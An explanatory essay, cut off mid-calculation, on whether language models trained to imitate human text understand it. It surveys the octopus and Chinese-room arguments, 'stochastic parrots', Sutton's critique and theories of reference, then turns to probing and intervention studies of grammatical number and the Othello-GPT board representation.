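# Do Language Models Trained to Imitate Human Text Understand What They Produce?

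## What imitation training is and what could count as understanding

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Most of their training consists of predicting text that people wrote, so a model might learn to use the word "gravity" faultlessly and still have no grasp of gravity. The best-known versions of this doubt are the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room and the more recent story of an eavesdropping octopus. The usual reply is that anything that predicts such text well enough must have picked up something about gravity. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the field remains deeply divided. The disagreement is partly about what the models do and partly about what the word "understanding"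 means.

### Predicting the next word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

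Training uses text that already exists, so the right answer for each guess is the word the author wrote. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) define the penalty for a guess, or loss, as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that word. Suppose the next word is "all". If p is 0.44, the loss is about 0.82, using natural logarithms. Earlier in training, the same network might have given "all" a probability of only 0.01, for a loss of about 4.61. The loss is zero when p is 1, and each halving of p adds about 0.69. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over as many as trillions of words.

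Training therefore lowers the average of −log p over a huge body of text. That average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often human writers continue such passages in each possible way, and in this sense next-token prediction is imitation. The formula has no term for truth. Jurafsky and Martin show what a model could learn from prediction with sentences such as "The square root of 4 is 2" and "The professor said that he". A model can lower its loss on the first by learning arithmetic and on the second by associating professors with men.

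The formula also doesn't specify how a network arrives at its probabilities. One simple method is counting. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues against the sceptical view that a model in effect tallies how often "The best pet is a" precedes "dog" and how often it precedes "cat". A table of counts gives little help with a sum that nobody has written down, so a network that could add would have a lower loss on such sums. Researchers have to examine the trained network to find out whether training has produced counting, adding or some mixture.

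### What post-training adds

After this first stage, a network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. This usually begins with fine-tuning on example requests and good responses, which is still imitation. Human raters then judge the model's outputs, and training shifts the model toward the ones they prefer. For "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, developers add reinforcement learning that rewards an outcome such as a correct answer.

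Training on preferences and rewards differs in kind from imitation. For example, a model can be rewarded for a correct proof that no one has written before. Current models are therefore not products of imitation alone, and a finished chatbot's success at a task does not by itself show what it learned from next-token prediction.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is inferring that predicting tokens is all a system does because training minimised its error in predicting them. Anyone who infers this overlooks post-training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of it. Millière and Buckner concede to sceptics that it is no great mystery when a model produces plausible chess moves after training on thousands of chess games, and that researchers can often trace an apparently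 surprising ability back to the data. Identifying the fallacy rebuts one argument against understanding, but does not show that models understand what they produce.

### Four meanings of the word

In the weakest sense, understanding a subject means being reliably good at it, including on unfamiliar problems. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls roughly this "functional understanding", the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and distinguishes it from human-like, embodied understanding.

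A more demanding use of "understanding" requires an internal model of the subject. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) takes the idea from Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 described a "thought model" whose parts are related in ways similar to the parts of the process it models. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to its target and supports reliable prediction. On Freeborn's account, understanding comes in degrees, from none in a system that has only memorised its training data to a great deal in one that captures the target's structure compactly and predicts well across many conditions. Such a model would explain a robust ability. A student who has memorised last year's exam will do badly on the next one, while a student with a working model of the subject can cope with both.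 However, *Why We Care About Understanding* allows that some robust abilities don't depend on such a model.

People also use "understanding" to mean knowing what words refer to. The worry is that a model might master every relation between "lemon", "sour" and "yellow" without anything connecting those words to lemons. Freeborn treats whether a language model understands language and whether it understands the world as separate questions that need different evidence.

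Finally, some people mean conscious experience by "understanding". Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. They also cite a survey in which 67% of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. Experiments on board games, maps or reasoning measure a model's answers and internal states, so they give evidence about ability and internal models. They give evidence about reference only when combined with a theory of meaning, and hardly any about experience, which can be left out of the discussion.

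### When an internal state represents something

To find an internal model, researchers need a standard for when a pattern of activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input, stands for something outside the network. Millière and Buckner require that the pattern reliably carry information about that thing and that the network use the information to guide what it does next.

Their example is grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", English requires "are", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Suppose a model correctly chooses "are" because some pattern in its activations represents the subject as plural.

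A probe tests the information condition. Researchers run many sentences through the model, record the activations and label each sentence singular or plural. They then train a simple predictor on these pairs. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts "plural" if the total is positive. If it also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations carry the information, but the model may not use it. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, an older model that learns to fill in blanked-out words. They found that linear probes could read number from both nouns and verbs, but that the two kinds of word encoded it differently. Erasing the verb encoding from the subject noun did not impair the model's subject-verb agreement, while erasing the noun's own encoding did. *Anthropomorphism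 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that models with different architectures can have similar internal geometry without being sensitive to the same property of the input.

The use condition calls for an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, located a few directions in BERT's activations that separate singular from plural, and moved each activation along them by the rule

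new activation = old activation − α × (its component along the number directions).

With α at 1, the rule erases number, so the model should do no better than chance. With α at 2 or more, it swaps singular and plural, so the model should get its verbs wrong. The second prediction is a much stronger test, because general damage to the network would be unlikely to make it choose the wrong verb most of the time. BERT chose the correct verb 91.7% of the time before the intervention and the wrong verb 84.6% of the time at the strongest setting. Applying the same change to words other than nouns and verbs did not affect how well BERT predicted them, whereas changes along random directions made its predictions much worse.

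The test sentences all followed one template, and filling in blanks is not quite next-token prediction. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found much the same in Pythia-70M, a small model that does predict the next token. When they removed "plural" features from a plural subject, the model produced singular verbs, and the reverse change also worked. "Singular" features had less effect, which suggests that the model treats singular as the absence of plural. Two larger models gave similar results.

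Millière and Buckner add that a representation must be able to be wrong. Flies usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes do too. If the state stands for whatever triggers it, it stands for "fly or bee" and can never be mistaken. For the response to a bee to count as an error, the state must have the *function* of detecting flies. On many theories, that function comes from a history of selection, which evolution provides for the frog. The nearest equivalent for a network is training, which keeps the internal states that help with the task.

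In the grammatical example, a model might be given a sentence with a singular subject and produce "are", while the probe classifies its activation as plural. If researchers then changed the activation to singular, leaving everything else alone, and the model produced "is", this would be good evidence that it had misrepresented the subject. As Millière and Buckner acknowledge, the test depends on a prior theory of what the internal state is for. A reader who rejects every such theory will conclude only that changing the activation changed the output.

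### From a single state to a world model

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. In the minimal sense that Millière and Buckner adopt, a world model is a representation of the things, relations or processes in a system's environment that preserves their structure and affects the system's behaviour. A network that answers questions about a family would have a world model of the family if relations among its internal states mirrored who is whose parent, and if its correct answers depended on that match. The second condition matters because, with enough internal values to choose from, someone can nearly always find a pattern that happens to match a family tree.

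Some researchers set two stronger requirements for a world model. The first is coherence, which means that the representation follows the rules of its domain throughout. A network that names Ann as Bea's mother but fails to name Bea as Ann's child has stored facts case by case. The second is use in planning, which means that the system can run the model forward or alter it to work out what would happen, for instance who would inherit if Bea died first. Othello-GPT, a network that learned a board game from lists of moves, is the standard example of a world model in the minimal sense, but whether it meets either stronger requirement is in doubt.

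Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be the grasp of connections and divide it into three tiers. Conceptual understanding connects the many appearances of one thing. For example, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across different descriptions, languages and pictures. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and at its best keeps track as the facts change. Principled understanding finds the rule behind many facts. Their main example is a tiny network that learned addition on a "clock" of 113 hours, where 55 + 71 makes 13. It first memorised the sums in its training set and failed on others. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums jumped to nearly 100%, and researchers found a mechanism inside it that adds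 numbers by combining rotations around a circle.

The tiers describe mechanisms, and one model may contain all of them alongside plain memorisation and crude rules of thumb. Beckmann and Queloz call the result a "motley mix". So a model can have a mechanism that counts as understanding and still use a simpler one to answer a given question.

### Performance and competence

That possibility is one reason test scores are hard to interpret. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a particular occasion, from competence, the underlying capacity that the test is meant to reveal. A model can perform well without the competence because the test questions were in its training data, or because a superficial cue correlates with the right answers. "The keys to the cabinet" is a small precaution against such a cue, since a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would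 fail. Controlling the training data is a stronger precaution. In work that Millière and Buckner cite, models trained only on sentences with subjects directly next to their verbs still made them agree in new sentences with many words in between.

Failed tests can also be misleading. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test of whether a model can follow another person's false belief. Someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", cannot see inside, and so believes that it holds chocolate. GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, passed tests of this type but often failed once the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed a detail, for example by making the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn. Many of these errors disappeared when later researchers spelled out what such details imply, for instance that a person can see into a transparent bag. At least some of the failures therefore came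 from a gap in what the models had picked up about bags. They do not prove, as they first seemed to, that the model had matched a familiar story without tracking anyone's beliefs.

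## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

Errors like the ones with the popcorn bag tend to disappear as models improve, so anyone who cites them as evidence against understanding soon needs new examples. Some critics argue from a model's training data instead of its output. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however much text it is given. Their argument is best known for a thought experiment about an octopus.

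### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and write to each other by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is good at finding statistical patterns. In time it learns to predict B's replies accurately. It also notices that certain words appear in similar contexts and can often replace one another. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

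O can manage small talk, because its purpose is mostly social and the replies only have to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and could not build the catapult. But B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about ropes and nails, so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O's reply here would reveal that it is not B. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

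According to the argument, O's reply about the catapult seems meaningful because A makes sense of it. People read by asking what the writer must have meant, even when there is no writer. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) gives the example of ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966 that ran on a few simple rules. One of them turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" The secretary of ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that the conversation with the program could be private. If people respond like this to a handful of rules, their impression that a chatbot understands them is poor evidence that it does.

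### The premises and where they come from

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I. This is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker could use e to get across. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. Listeners do this with the help of the expression's standing meaning, which stays the same across contexts. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the standing meaning involves an emperor, while the intent is a pose with one hand inside the coat. With these definitions, the argument runs:

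1. Meaning connects expressions with something outside language: what speakers intend and what those intentions are about.
2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. Expressions on their own carry too little information for a learner to work out what they connect with.
4. So a system trained only on such data cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller offer a test to support the claim about missing information. A model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, without seeing any program's inputs or outputs, and is then asked to run a program. They call the test ridiculous and say that this is the point, since the code alone does not include instructions for executing it. They also cite research on children. In one experiment, infants who were learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker,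 but not from Mandarin television or radio. This research supports their claim only weakly. Television supplies pictures and voices as well as words, so the result suggests that infants need interaction, and it is little evidence of what a very different learner could get from trillions of words.

Part of the argument comes from Searle's Chinese room thought experiment of 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written Chinese questions by following rules in a library of books. The answers look fluent to people outside, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding. Critics answered that the whole system, books included, might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle replied that the person could memorise the books and would still know no Chinese. Bender and Koller also distinguish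 handling forms from understanding them, but where Searle assumes the room answers perfectly, they predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Their claim is riskier than Searle's because researchers can look for such a test.

The claim that expressions carry too little information goes back to Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words. Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem, where grounding is the connection between symbols and the things they refer to. Scholars do decipher dead languages from texts, but Harnad attributed this to the language and experience of the world they already have, whereas the octopus starts with neither. Unlike a dictionary, however, a large body of text contains statistics about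 how people use words when they describe the world, and much of the later dispute is about how much a learner can get from those statistics.

### What "stochastic parrot" added

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about the risks of ever larger models, including their energy use and the biases in poorly documented web text. But it also describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities and without reference to meaning. ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) According to the paper, the resulting text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind.

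The parrot passage goes further than the octopus argument. Bender and Koller's premises leave open how O makes its predictions, and its method could be very sophisticated. The parrot passage describes the method and denies that any model of the world lies behind the text, which is a claim about the inside of the network. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates seven claims that people make with the phrase. On one reading, a language model only records which tokens tend to follow which, as older word-counting models did. On another, its apparent reasoning will collapse on unfamiliar problems. On a third, using language means being answerable to other people for what one says, so no improvement in ability could refute the claim. The essay objects that critics who lose the argument on one reading can switch to another and keep the same slogan. That objection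 seems right about the slogan but less fair to the paper, which distinguishes neural models from the word-counting kind, as a reader points out below the essay.

In 2026 Bender limited what the phrase "stochastic parrots" applies to but kept the claim behind it. According to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, a summary of an interview with IEEE Spectrum, Bender meant the phrase for language models that generate text, not for AI in general, and did not mean it as an insult. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), Bender repeats that languages have form and meaning and that models manipulate only form. In November, in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender again denied that there is a mind behind the text. The encyclopedia article offers an alternative to the claim that models reason, which is that a model tracks how word forms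 are distributed and the people who test it read reasoning into the output.

Others who defend the phrase "stochastic parrots" differ over its details. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, distinguishes language models from the larger AI systems built around them, and does not count those systems as stochastic parrots. Salvaggio (2026) went through the passage sentence by sentence and found it hardest to accept the claim that a language model's text involves no model of the reader. Companies use human feedback to tune what a chatbot writes, which fits its text to an imagined reader.

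### Sutton's argument about prediction

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, has a separate objection that does not depend on a theory of meaning. In a 2025 interview (Patel's *Richard Sutton*), Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that a system would have to build a model of the world to emulate trillions of words of internet text. Sutton disagreed, arguing that people have models of the world, but a system that mimics people learns to predict what they would say, not what would happen.

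Sutton uses "a model of the world" to mean a transition model, a set of beliefs about what will happen if you take a certain action. An agent gets one by acting and correcting itself when the result is not what it expected. Patel objected that next-token prediction already works like this, since the network makes a prediction and is then adjusted according to its error. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, which makes it an action rather than the world's response to one. A chatbot can predict how a user will react if someone asks it to, but the network does not change if the user does something else. Sutton makes an exception for mathematics, where a system can work out consequences by computation and can have finding a proof as its goal. This exception matters for the proofs that AI has since found. In the physical world, Sutton holds, an agent must learn the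 consequences of its actions from experience.

The octopus lacks a connection between words and things, while Sutton's mimic lacks correction by events, and a system can have either without the other. A chess program that learns by playing against itself gets plenty of correction but has no words. A program that learned to caption photographs by copying human captions would get some of the grounding that Bender and Koller ask for, but Sutton could still object that it had learned only what people say about photographs.

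The contrast between what people say and what happens is less sharp than Sutton makes it, because people write down a great deal of what happens. The likely next words after "She let go of the glass and it" depend on gravity as well as on the writer. Laboratory notes and weather records also describe events, and a network that predicts such text well must to some extent predict the events. Sutton's argument is stronger where what people write differs from what happens. If most people who write about some physical set-up get the outcome wrong, next-token prediction loss is lowest for a model that predicts their mistake. Text also provides little direct information about actions whose results nobody has recorded.

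### Reference through other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, question whether a model's training data are only form in the sense the argument requires. The data are strings of text, but these strings have histories, which may be enough to connect the model's words with the world.

Their argument draws on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers of his language could tell the difference. Saul Kripke made a similar case for names. Someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist can still talk about Feynman, because the name has come down through a chain of speakers that begins with people who knew him. If reference works this way, a learner can inherit the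 link between the word "elm" and the trees from people who wrote about them, without having to reconstruct it from patterns in text.

The main difficulty is intention. On Kripke's account, a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the speaker they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain. If this intention requires a conscious decision, a language model presumably lacks it. But next-token prediction does produce a stable tendency to follow the community's usage, and philosophers disagree about whether such a tendency is enough to meet Kripke's condition.

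Even if the argument from inherited reference succeeds, it shows only that a model's words refer to things, and leaves open how much the model knows about those things. In Putnam's example, a speaker can refer to elms while knowing almost nothing about them. By the same reasoning, O's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts, and O would still be unable to help with the catapult.

### Meaning as a role in a web of concepts

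Other philosophers reject the premise that meaning is a connection with something outside language. On a conceptual-role theory, a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. "Lemon" gets its meaning from its connections with concepts such as "sour", "yellow" and "fruit". The theory works well for "unicorn", which has a meaning although there are no unicorns for it to refer to. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models probably capture important parts of meaning in this way. They add that researchers cannot determine whether a model has meanings from its architecture, training data or objective, and must instead examine how its internal states relate to one another.

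If they are right, Harnad's dictionary is less hopeless than it looks, because the circle of definitions is part of what the words mean. But the theory has well-known problems. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that looks and behaves just like water but has a different chemical composition. For people there who know no chemistry, the word "water" has the same role in thought as it has for their counterparts on Earth, but it refers to a different liquid, so a word's role does not determine what it refers to. A second problem is deciding which connections count toward a word's meaning. If they all do, two people who disagree about whether lemons are good for colds have different concepts of a lemon, and hardly anyone ever means the same thing as anyone else.

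The usual response is to treat conceptual role as one part of meaning and reference as another. Bender and Koller come close to this view when they call similarity between words a weak reflection of meaning. The remaining dispute is over how much of meaning text can teach.

### The training objective and what it selects

The redescription fallacy is the inference from "training minimised prediction error" to "predicting is all the system does". Pointing out this fallacy is a good objection to only some of these arguments. It counts against the parrot passage when people infer the haphazard stitching from the training objective, and against Sutton's suggestion that a system trained to mimic people cannot contain a model of the world. A network might predict what people say using an internal model of what they are talking about. The objection does not defeat the octopus argument, because Bender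 and Koller reason from what is missing from the data. Even if O had an elaborate internal model, they could ask what connects any part of it with coconuts.

Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, take up that question for neural networks, which compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols. They distinguish five things called grounding, including links to the senses and links between words, and argue that the relevant one is reference. Their answer uses the theory of function behind the frog and its flies, on which a history of selection determines what an internal state represents. Next-token prediction selects states that help to predict text, so one can object that their function concerns only text. Human feedback changes what training selects for. If raters prefer answers that give the correct height of a mountain, training favours internal states that help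 the model get the height right, and the function of those states then concerns the mountain. Mollo and Millière think that some models with such post-training refer to things in the world, and that neither a body nor training on images is necessary or sufficient for this.

The weak point is that raters reward what they believe to be correct, or what reads well, so the function that training selects could be to please raters rather than to be right about mountains. Rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs, avoid this problem, but such checks exist only in some domains.

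Bender and Koller could accept much of this. Their argument covers systems trained only to predict strings, and they explicitly exclude systems whose training data add information beyond form. Current chatbots have also had post-training, and often training on pictures, so the octopus argument applies to only one stage of their training and cannot show that the finished product lacks meaning.

### Blockhead and the size of a lookup table

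Bender and Koller argue that O could not get by on quantity of text alone, because people constantly have new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block had described a machine that relies on stored conversations. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into, say, an hour. At each turn, the machine, now known as Blockhead, finds a stored conversation that begins like the present one and sends the next line. It would pass any conversation test of that length. Block judged it about as intelligent as a toaster, because the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers. So good conversation alone does not prove intelligence, since it matters how the machine produces its replies.

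A language model cannot literally be a Blockhead, a machine that looks up every reply in a stored table, though people sometimes describe it as one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different sequences of 100 tokens. Nearly all of these are nonsense, but suppose that only two continuations make sense at each step. A passage of 300 tokens could then continue in about 10^90 ways, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. No network has room for such a table. Large models do store some passages word for word, but in general a network has to compute a continuation for text that was not in its training data.

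An early arithmetic test supports this. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) asked GPT-3 to add three-digit numbers, and it got about 80% of the answers right. They searched its training data for 2,000 of the problems and found 17. So a model that doesn't grasp meaning need not be memorising pairs, though Bender and Koller's reply seems to assume it must be. A network that computes its answers may still do so crudely. It could save space with thousands of rules of thumb, each covering a few cases, and Block's lesson would apply to it too.

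### What a learner can provably get from text

Colleagues pointed out a gap in Bender and Koller's Java test. Public code contains unit tests, short checks that include the output a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller replied that a learner would need a built-in ability to recognise and interpret these checks, which would already be partial grounding. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out mathematically how much a learner could get from checks of this kind.

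They call such statements assertions, and an example is a line of code asserting that 2 + 3 equals 5. In their set-up, the learner can pick any two expressions and any context and find out whether an assertion that they are equal would hold there. The learner only has to represent expressions so that it can tell from the representations whether two of them have the same value, which the paper calls emulation. It does not have to discover what the expressions refer to.

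When every expression has the same value in all contexts, as in plain arithmetic, a learner can emulate the language with a simple method. To represent "2 + 3", the learner goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order and uses the first one with the same value, perhaps "5", as its label. Every expression equal to five then gets the same label, even though the learner has never seen five objects.

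Variables make meaning harder to learn from text. The expression "n < M", where M is a fixed limit that the learner cannot see, has the same value as the expression "true" whenever n is below M. A learner that has tried a million values of n and found agreement each time may not have reached M yet, and no finite number of questions can rule this out. Merrill and colleagues prove that for some classes of languages, no algorithm can emulate every language in the class.

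They conclude that ungrounded models appear to be fundamentally limited, but both the positive and negative results depend on their assumptions. The positive result assumes that the learner can get truthful answers to any question, which no collection of web pages provides. Under the negative result, a learner fails if it mishandles even the most contrived expressions, a standard that people would also fail. Both results also concern only whether expressions have the same meaning, so O could learn that "coconut" and "fruit of the coconut palm" are interchangeable and still be unable to pick out a coconut.

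### What experiments could and could not settle

Bender and Koller made an easily checked prediction in an appendix, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, which appeared the same year with no post-training, got every two-digit addition right in tests by Brown and colleagues. This refutes the prediction, but defenders of the argument can still reply that text can fully reproduce the structure of arithmetic and not that of physical objects such as coconuts. A fairer test would use physical situations that no one has described, since a model trained on the web could draw on advice about bears that the islanders' cable never carried. If models trained on text alone handled such situations well, it would be hard to maintain that form carries too little information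 about the world.

If no model of the world lies behind the text, as the parrot passage claims, researchers should find no states inside a network that both mirror the structure of a domain and affect the output. Probes and interventions can test this prediction directly. Piantadosi and Hill's view implies instead that relations among a model's internal states resemble those among the corresponding human concepts.

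To test Sutton's claim, researchers would need cases where what people say differs from what happens. They could describe physical set-ups that most people misjudge and see whether a model trained only by imitation predicts the common mistake or the real outcome. The set-ups would have to be new, since textbooks discuss the famous ones. Researchers could also change the rules of a simulated world and measure how well the model predicts the effects of its own actions there. They don't need an experiment to check Sutton's remark that a chatbot's network does not change when its predictions turn out wrong. The remark correctly describes how companies usually run these models, though they could run them differently.

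Measuring a network cannot by itself settle what its words refer to, because that depends on which theory of reference we accept. Two networks could have identical weights even though one was trained on text from Earth and the other on word-for-word identical text from Twin Earth, where "water" names a different liquid. On an externalist theory, "water" would refer to different liquids in the two networks, although every measurement of the networks would come out the same. Whether a model's tendency to follow common usage counts as an intention, and whether a speaker must be answerable to others, also depend on which theory we accept.

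In 2020 researchers were building translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller admitted that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion that text alone cannot teach meaning. But they also suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. Someone who says the same about every task can keep the conclusion whatever the models do, but "understanding" will then no longer mean an ability that any task could reveal.

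## A model trained on Othello moves that tracks the board

The claim that language models produce text without a model of the world is easiest to check when that world is small and completely known, as in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on lists of Othello moves, then searched its activations for a representation of the board.

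### How a move changes the board

In Othello, two players, Black and White, place discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line, horizontal, vertical or diagonal, between itself and another disc of the player's colour. All the trapped discs then flip to that colour. A player with no legal move must pass. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

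Flipping makes the board hard to recover from a list of moves. If letters stand for rows and numbers for columns, D5 starts out white. Black opens at C5, which traps D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White replies at C6, which traps D5 on the diagonal between C6 and E4 and turns it white again. The record of the game so far, "C5, C6", does not mention D5, although the disc there has changed colour twice. If White had replied at C4 instead, D5 would still be black. The legal moves depend on these colours, so a reliable method for predicting them must somehow account for flips.

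### Training on lists of moves

The network, called Othello-GPT, has the same design as a GPT language model but only eight layers and about 25 million adjustable numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. Nothing in the set-up indicates that C4 is next to B4, or that there is a board. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from a collection of about 140,000 championship games. Both versions were trained to predict the next token, with no reward for winning.

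They then tested whether the network's most probable next move was legal in games outside the training data. The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the championship version 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained another version on 20 million random games that never opened with C5, excluding a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on unfamiliar games was still only 0.02%.

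### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues next trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, while nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, misclassified as few as 1.7%. A nonlinear probe might compute the board itself instead of reading it from the activations, so the researchers also tried nonlinear probes on an untrained Othello-GPT, where they misclassified about 25% of squares. The probes' accuracy on the trained network therefore depended on what that network had learned.

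To find out whether the network used this information, they edited it. They gave the network part of a game, chose one square and changed the activations until the probe classified that square differently, for example as black instead of white. Each small step followed the rule

new activation = old activation − α × (gradient of the probe's error on the edited board),

where α sets the size of the step and the gradient gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. Later layers tended to restore the original disc, so the researchers repeated the edit in several layers.

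If the edited board has N legal moves, the network's N most probable moves should be exactly those. Li and colleagues counted the moves that were wrongly included or missing. Judged against the edited boards in 1,000 test cases, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. No training game could have shown the network which moves follow from such a board, so it cannot have looked up the answer for the whole position.

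The same technique shows which squares matter to a prediction. In the version trained on random games, changing a square usually made the top move much less likely only if that square helped make the move legal. In the version trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect of a network that predicts strong players' moves.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. This raised the accuracy of linear probes from about 75%, with the labels black, white and empty, to as much as 99.6%.

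A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. No weighted sum of ownership and turn can express this condition, so a linear probe cannot recover colour from them. The network's coding suits the game because the rules are the same for both players, so the same computations can serve both.

A linear probe is too simple to replay a game, which largely removes the worry that the probe, rather than the network, was computing the board. It also makes the activations easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction for a square, and the network then made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average was 0.02. They also found a direction for discs that had just flipped, although the training data don't record flips.

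These results hold for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board and that their features were similar.

A network trained to predict Othello moves may keep track of the board partly because the information will be useful later in the game. Ordinary training adjusts what the network computes at each move to help with later predictions as well as the next one. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares this with "myopic" training, in which the computation at each move serves only the prediction made there. The myopic network represented the board much less well, which suggests that usefulness for later predictions matters. But it was also harder to train and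 worse at predicting moves, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

### How much the moves give away

Without a standard of comparison, 75% accuracy might look like fairly good evidence that the network tracks the colour of each disc. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score means little until researchers know how much of it simple features of the input could supply. Garg calls the best score from a stated set of such features the floor, and the best score from the full input the ceiling. The gap between them is the headroom. A probe's share of the headroom is

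headroom score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A score of 0 means the probe does only as well as the simple features, and 1 means it recovers everything the input determines. The score is negative if the probe does worse than the simple features.

In Othello, the computation in question is flipping. Garg's floor therefore uses features such as whether a player has moved to a square, which player it was and how long ago. In effect this is the board as it would look if discs never flipped. A predictor trained on these features classified 80% of squares correctly, whereas always giving the most common answer would score 46%. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves fully determine the board. Garg's own linear probe for black, white and empty scored 0.74, so its headroom score is

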